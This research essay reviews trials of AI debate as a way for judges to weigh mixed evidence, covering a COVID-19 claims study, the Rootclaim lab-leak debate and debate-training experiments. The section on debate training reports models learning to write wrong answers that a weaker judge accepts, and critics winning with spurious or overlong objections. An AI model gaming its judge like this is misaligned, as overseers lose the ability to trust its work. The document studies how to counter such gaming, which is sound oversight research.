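In the design that Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018, Alice writes the summary and Bob objects. She writes that stockings reduce clots by 90%, with high certainty. Bob points out that these clots caused no symptoms, and the judge confirms this by checking one row of the table. Bob can expose a false figure or a specific omission this way, but he has more trouble with emphasis, since every sentence in a slanted summary may be true. Bob can cherry-pick too, by attacking a trivial mistake in an otherwise sound summary, so an objection should win only if correcting the mistake would change the conclusion.

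If each side writes its own summary, Alice reports the 90% reduction and Bob reports that none of 2,821 travellers had a clot with symptoms. Both are telling the truth, so the judge has no contradiction to check and can't tell what both left out. Having both debaters fill in the same summary-of-findings table helps, because the judge can then go straight to the cells where they differ. Someone else should choose the rows before the debate, or each side will ask for the outcomes that suit it.

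If both debaters must sign one text, as in Kantrowitz's court, they can agree on both facts. The remaining question is whether fewer symptomless clots mean fewer dangerous ones, and the judge can use the whole reading budget on that question.

| Design | Where cherry-picking can enter | What one check can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Alice writes, Bob objects | Alice's choice of outcomes and emphasis, and Bob's choice of trivial mistakes | A false figure or a named omission |
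| Each writes a summary | Both selections, which may hardly overlap | A direct contradiction |
| Both sign one text | Refusing to sign unwelcome facts | One disputed statement, or one agreed statement that is false |

Sometimes a signed text makes even that check unnecessary. Suppose the debaters agree that the twenty weak findings multiply the odds on a claim by 3,325, but disagree about how much one striking finding counts against it. Bob says this finding divides the odds by 10, and Alice says by 2. If the odds start even, they end at about 330 to 1 by Bob's figure or 1,660 to 1 by Alice's, so the judge can accept the claim either way.

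A dishonest debater will try to avoid this by refusing to sign any statements. The judge can discourage that by picking one refused statement at random, checking it, and ruling against whoever was wrong about it. A debater who refuses ten true statements and one false one then has a ten-in-eleven chance of losing. The penalty should apply only to statements about things the judge can check reliably, such as the number of studies or the size of an effect. If it also applied to certainty grades, it would often punish an honest debater for an ordinary difference of opinion.

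Debaters with opposing interests are unlikely to hide the same fact, but both can overlook the same study or believe the same mistake. The judge should therefore occasionally check a statement that nobody disputes. If one in ten of the agreed statements is false, a single random check will find a false one only 10% of the time, so these checks are more useful for learning over many debates how far to trust agreed statements than for correcting any one verdict.

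## What have trials of debate on mixed evidence shown?

Debate has helped judges in several trials since 2024, but a single fact or error could settle most of the questions in those trials. The best-documented debate over a large body of mixed evidence was between people. Its judges were paid for about 100 hours of work, and their calculations depended on how much weight they gave one finding.

### Disputed claims about COVID-19

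*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes a trial with human judges who already had strong views. The researchers chose 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had labelled each claim true or false by checking it against journal articles. The 68 judges all lived in the United States. Half held mainstream views, and the rest were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

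Each judge gave an initial verdict on a claim, read three rounds of argument, asked questions, and gave a final verdict, which took about 11 minutes in total. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued opposite sides. In the comparison, called consultancy, a single copy argued one side, which was correct about half the time. The models could cite web pages, some of them misinformation, but the judges couldn't read the sources for themselves.

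| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its lead over consultancy was 15 points among mainstream judges and 5 among sceptics, though that difference could be due to chance. The leads differed because mainstream judges did worse after consultancy, while sceptics did slightly better. The two groups were about equally accurate before they read any arguments, so many of the claims may not have engaged their beliefs strongly.

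The judges' confidence also became slightly more accurate after debate. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231, where always answering 50% would score 0.25. After consultancy, their score worsened to 0.335.

The comparison favours debate in two ways. First, the consultant defended the wrong answer about half the time. Based on the published figures, judges answered correctly 84% of the time when it defended the right answer and 37% when it didn't. If judges had trusted the consultant just as much but it had been right more than about 70% of the time, they would have been more accurate with it than with debate. Second, the researchers chose the debate judges from people who had already taken part in the consultancy sessions, keeping the 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully.

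GPT-4o judged the debates with 69.8% accuracy, about the same as people. Its accuracy rose to between 77% and 79% when the researchers told it to imitate individual participants.

Most of the claims were about a single finding. A few depended on a body of research, such as the claim that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients, but the researchers did not report results for those separately. The trial therefore shows little about whether debate helps people combine evidence.

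### Two dozen items and two paid judges

The Rootclaim debate, whose result came out in February 2024, did require the judges to add up evidence. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, created Rootclaim to settle disputed questions by multiplying likelihood ratios, and he offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. One of these conclusions was that the COVID-19 virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student, took the bet and argued that the virus had spread from animals at a market.

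Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024) describes the three sessions, which lasted about 15 hours in all. The judges were Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who has worked on viruses, and Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur trained in bacteriology and immunology. The debaters chose them together and paid each $5,000. Both judges ruled for Miller.

Alexander compared how the debaters and judges weighed about two dozen pieces of evidence. The table below gives their figures in decibans. Positive weights favour a laboratory leak and negative weights favour an animal origin.

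| Item | Wilf | Miller | Stansifer | Van Treuren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds, given an outbreak in Wuhan | +19 | +6 | +21 | +22 |
| First known cases at the Huanan Seafood Market | −3 | −36 | −33 | −30 |
| An insertion that helps the virus infect human airways | +13 | +7 | +13 | +14 |
| The unusual form of that insertion | −6 | −33 | 0 | −18 |
| No suitable starting virus in the laboratory's published lists | −3 | −30 | −3 | −20 |
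| All other items | +7 | −121 | −29 | +7 |
| **Total** | **+27** | **−207** | **−31** | **−25** |

Wilf's total gives odds of 533 to 1 for a leak. The judges' totals give odds of 1,302 to 1 and 285 to 1 for an animal origin, and Miller's gives about 5 × 10²⁰ to 1. But in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander apologised for not making it clear that Miller's extreme figures were pure trolling.

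Without Miller's total, the largest gap is between Wilf and Stansifer, whose totals differ by a factor of nearly 700,000. The difference in how they weighted the market accounts for about half of that gap in decibans. If Stansifer had given the market the same weight as Wilf, his total would have fallen to 1.3 to 1 for an animal origin. With the same change, van Treuren's total would have favoured a leak by 1.75 to 1. If Wilf had used Stansifer's weight, his total would have been about 2 to 1 for an animal origin.

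After hours of argument about two dozen items, one finding was left that could decide the verdict. A recursive debate would have gone straight to that finding, and the random draw used by Li and colleagues would have given it a higher chance of being picked.

Similar totals don't show that two judges have read the evidence in the same way. Van Treuren's and Stansifer's totals were within a factor of five of each other, but Van Treuren gave 20 decibans to the lack of a suitable starting virus and Stansifer gave it only 3. They also disagreed about the unusual form of the insertion and about the remaining items, and these differences largely cancelled out.

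### Why the totals differed

Miller argued that about one in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked at the market, so a leak would be very unlikely to show up there first. Wilf replied that a likelihood ratio also needs the chance that an animal outbreak would show up at that market, which he put below 3%. He also thought a crowded market with cold, wet surfaces had at least a 1% chance of being the site of the first visible cluster after a leak. His figures give a ratio of at most 3, compared with the roughly 10,000 suggested by Miller's argument.

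Alexander disagreed, partly because scientists had warned about live-animal markets years before the pandemic. He also thought imported food or infected workers explained most of the later market outbreaks Wilf had cited. Both sides could do the arithmetic correctly and still get very different answers, because they disagreed about what to expect under each hypothesis.

The debaters also treated the risk of their own mistakes differently. Wilf thought ratios as extreme as 10,000 are rarely justified outside well-understood fields, since the argument behind them may be wrong. For example, a DNA match might have a one in a billion chance of being a coincidence, but a laboratory mix-up is far more likely. He said he could have claimed the insertion had only a one in a million chance of arising naturally, but he gave it a ratio of 20.

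Wilf complained in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024) that this caution had counted against him, because the judges settled between his moderate figures and Miller's extreme ones. The judges denied relying only on the calculations, but the problem is real. Suppose each side has one finding that seems to favor it by 10,000 to 1, so the two cancel. If one debater cautiously reduces his figure to 20 to 1 and the other reduces nothing, the judge is left with 500 to 1 in favor of the less cautious debater. Both sides need to apply the same discount, though Alexander pointed out that nobody knows how large it should be.

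Overlap between pieces of evidence added to the confusion. On one slide, Miller multiplied the odds from about twenty steps to get 5 × 10²⁵ to 1 against a leak. Alexander gave the example of two oddities in the insertion, with chances of 1 in 10 and 1 in 20 if scientists had designed it. Multiplying them gives 1 in 200, but scientists who made one unusual choice might well have made another, perhaps because they were deliberately testing unusual designs.

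Wilf also pointed out that both sides should rarely have very strong evidence. If each side has a finding that favors it 10,000 to 1, a 1 in 10,000 coincidence has happened whichever side is right, so an error in one of the estimates is more likely. Alexander partly accepted this and lowered some of his figures. But he noted that a virus has many features, and anyone who looks through fifty of them should expect to find a 1 in 50 coincidence.

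Neither judge put much faith in the calculation. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words about the evidence before adding his calculation, and doubted that it was an appropriate way to estimate the odds. Van Treuren reasoned both intuitively and with numbers, and was relieved that the two approaches gave the same answer. He thought that Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity". Legibility is still useful in a debate, because anyone can look at the table and see where the disagreement is.

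The case can't show whether debate leads judges to the truth, because there is no agreed answer to check the verdict against. The debaters were also unevenly matched. Wilf said in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the origins of COVID-19 than anyone else in the world. Wilf later asked for written debates, which depend less on memory and quick replies. Alexander suggested a better test of Rootclaim's method, which is to train five people in it and see whether they independently reach the same answers to hard questions.

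### Stories, code and mathematics

Most experiments on AI debate have used questions with known answers, which lets researchers score the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see. Human judges answered 88% of questions about the story correctly, compared with 60% without help. In other experiments that year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues got more mixed results when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. The answer to a question about a story often lies in a few lines that a debater can quote, so the judge has little evidence to combine.

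More recently, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model trains to win debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether it was right. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the judge decided.

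Without Bob, Alice learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training with an answer key. The stable accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

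Kenton and colleagues had to limit Bob's criticism to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 150 words is enough to identify a mistake in a calculation, but a debater defending a conclusion that rests on twenty findings would have only seven or eight words for each. Such a debater needs the extra length that Bob used to win over the judge. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can also keep an honest critic from explaining a point clearly.

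Other teams have had trouble with critics. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training on easier mathematics problems made the solutions more accurate but taught the critic to win with spurious objections.

The research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training without changing the models. For each question, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution, and 20 replies to each criticism. It then simulated debaters that chose whichever of these did best with the judge. The main experiments covered 28 questions on programming, formal mathematical proofs and visual puzzles.

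When the simulated Alice chose programming solutions purely to please the judge, her accuracy fell as her win rate rose. Adding a critic reversed this. A round of replies raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Using the critic's best arguments instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Most of the benefit here came from having any critic at all, whereas Irving and colleagues had expected competition between two strong debaters to make debate work.

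The critics in this experiment could not reason privately before they spoke. They often raised several mistaken objections before they found a real error, and by then the judge was likely to distrust them.

Kenton and colleagues report that Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the same holds for mixed evidence, the critic would have to be better than the judge at weighing findings, which is a different skill from spotting a programming error.

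None of these programming, mathematics or puzzle questions is settled by accumulating evidence. A program that fails one valid test is wrong, however many others it passes. The one-flaw rule suits such questions, but good results on them don't show that a judge can still recognize a strong case after hearing twenty fair but minor objections to it.

### Judges who have already seen the answer

Judges in these trials usually start without knowing which answer the AI system prefers, but in practice people will often know. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 questions each on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and then did about 20 minutes of research online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received GPT-4's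 suggestions for what to look up.

The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people would have done just as well by accepting its answers without any research. Experts thought only 39% of its suggestions on the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

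Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including wrong ones, though the increase was smaller for those. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. That is weak evidence if the search was unlikely to find a contradiction. Suppose 20 minutes of research exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one. Finding no contradiction then favors the answer being right by a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.7, or about 1.5 decibans.

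In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people could talk to an older AI model before answering. Those who also saw a one-turn debate, with AI-written arguments for both answers, were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest. The model alone was right 75% of the time. The researchers did not test longer debates and say that little can be learned from their results about stronger methods.

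Their baseline, an adviser, is harder to beat than the consultant in the COVID-19 trial because it gives its own best answer. They knew of no published test in which people supervising a leading AI model with any such method had done better than people who simply consulted it. That is the comparison that matters to someone who could just ask the model what the evidence shows.

### The variables that these trials left out

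None of these trials varied the number of findings behind a claim or how much those findings overlapped, and none tested how much reading time a judge needs to weigh them. Kenton and colleagues came closest by setting word limits, as did Arcadia Alignment by adding rounds, but these changed how much the judge read about a single solution.

The biological test cases of Igoe and colleagues would suit a direct test because they have known answers and up to sixteen findings each. Researchers could give two debaters all the findings and let the judge read four, eight or sixteen. In some debates, they could include several findings from the same experiment without telling the judge. The comparison groups should include judges who read a random sample and judges who ask one model for its honest answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy, the researchers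 would need about 350 verdicts in each group, fewer than the 448 debates in the COVID-19 trial.
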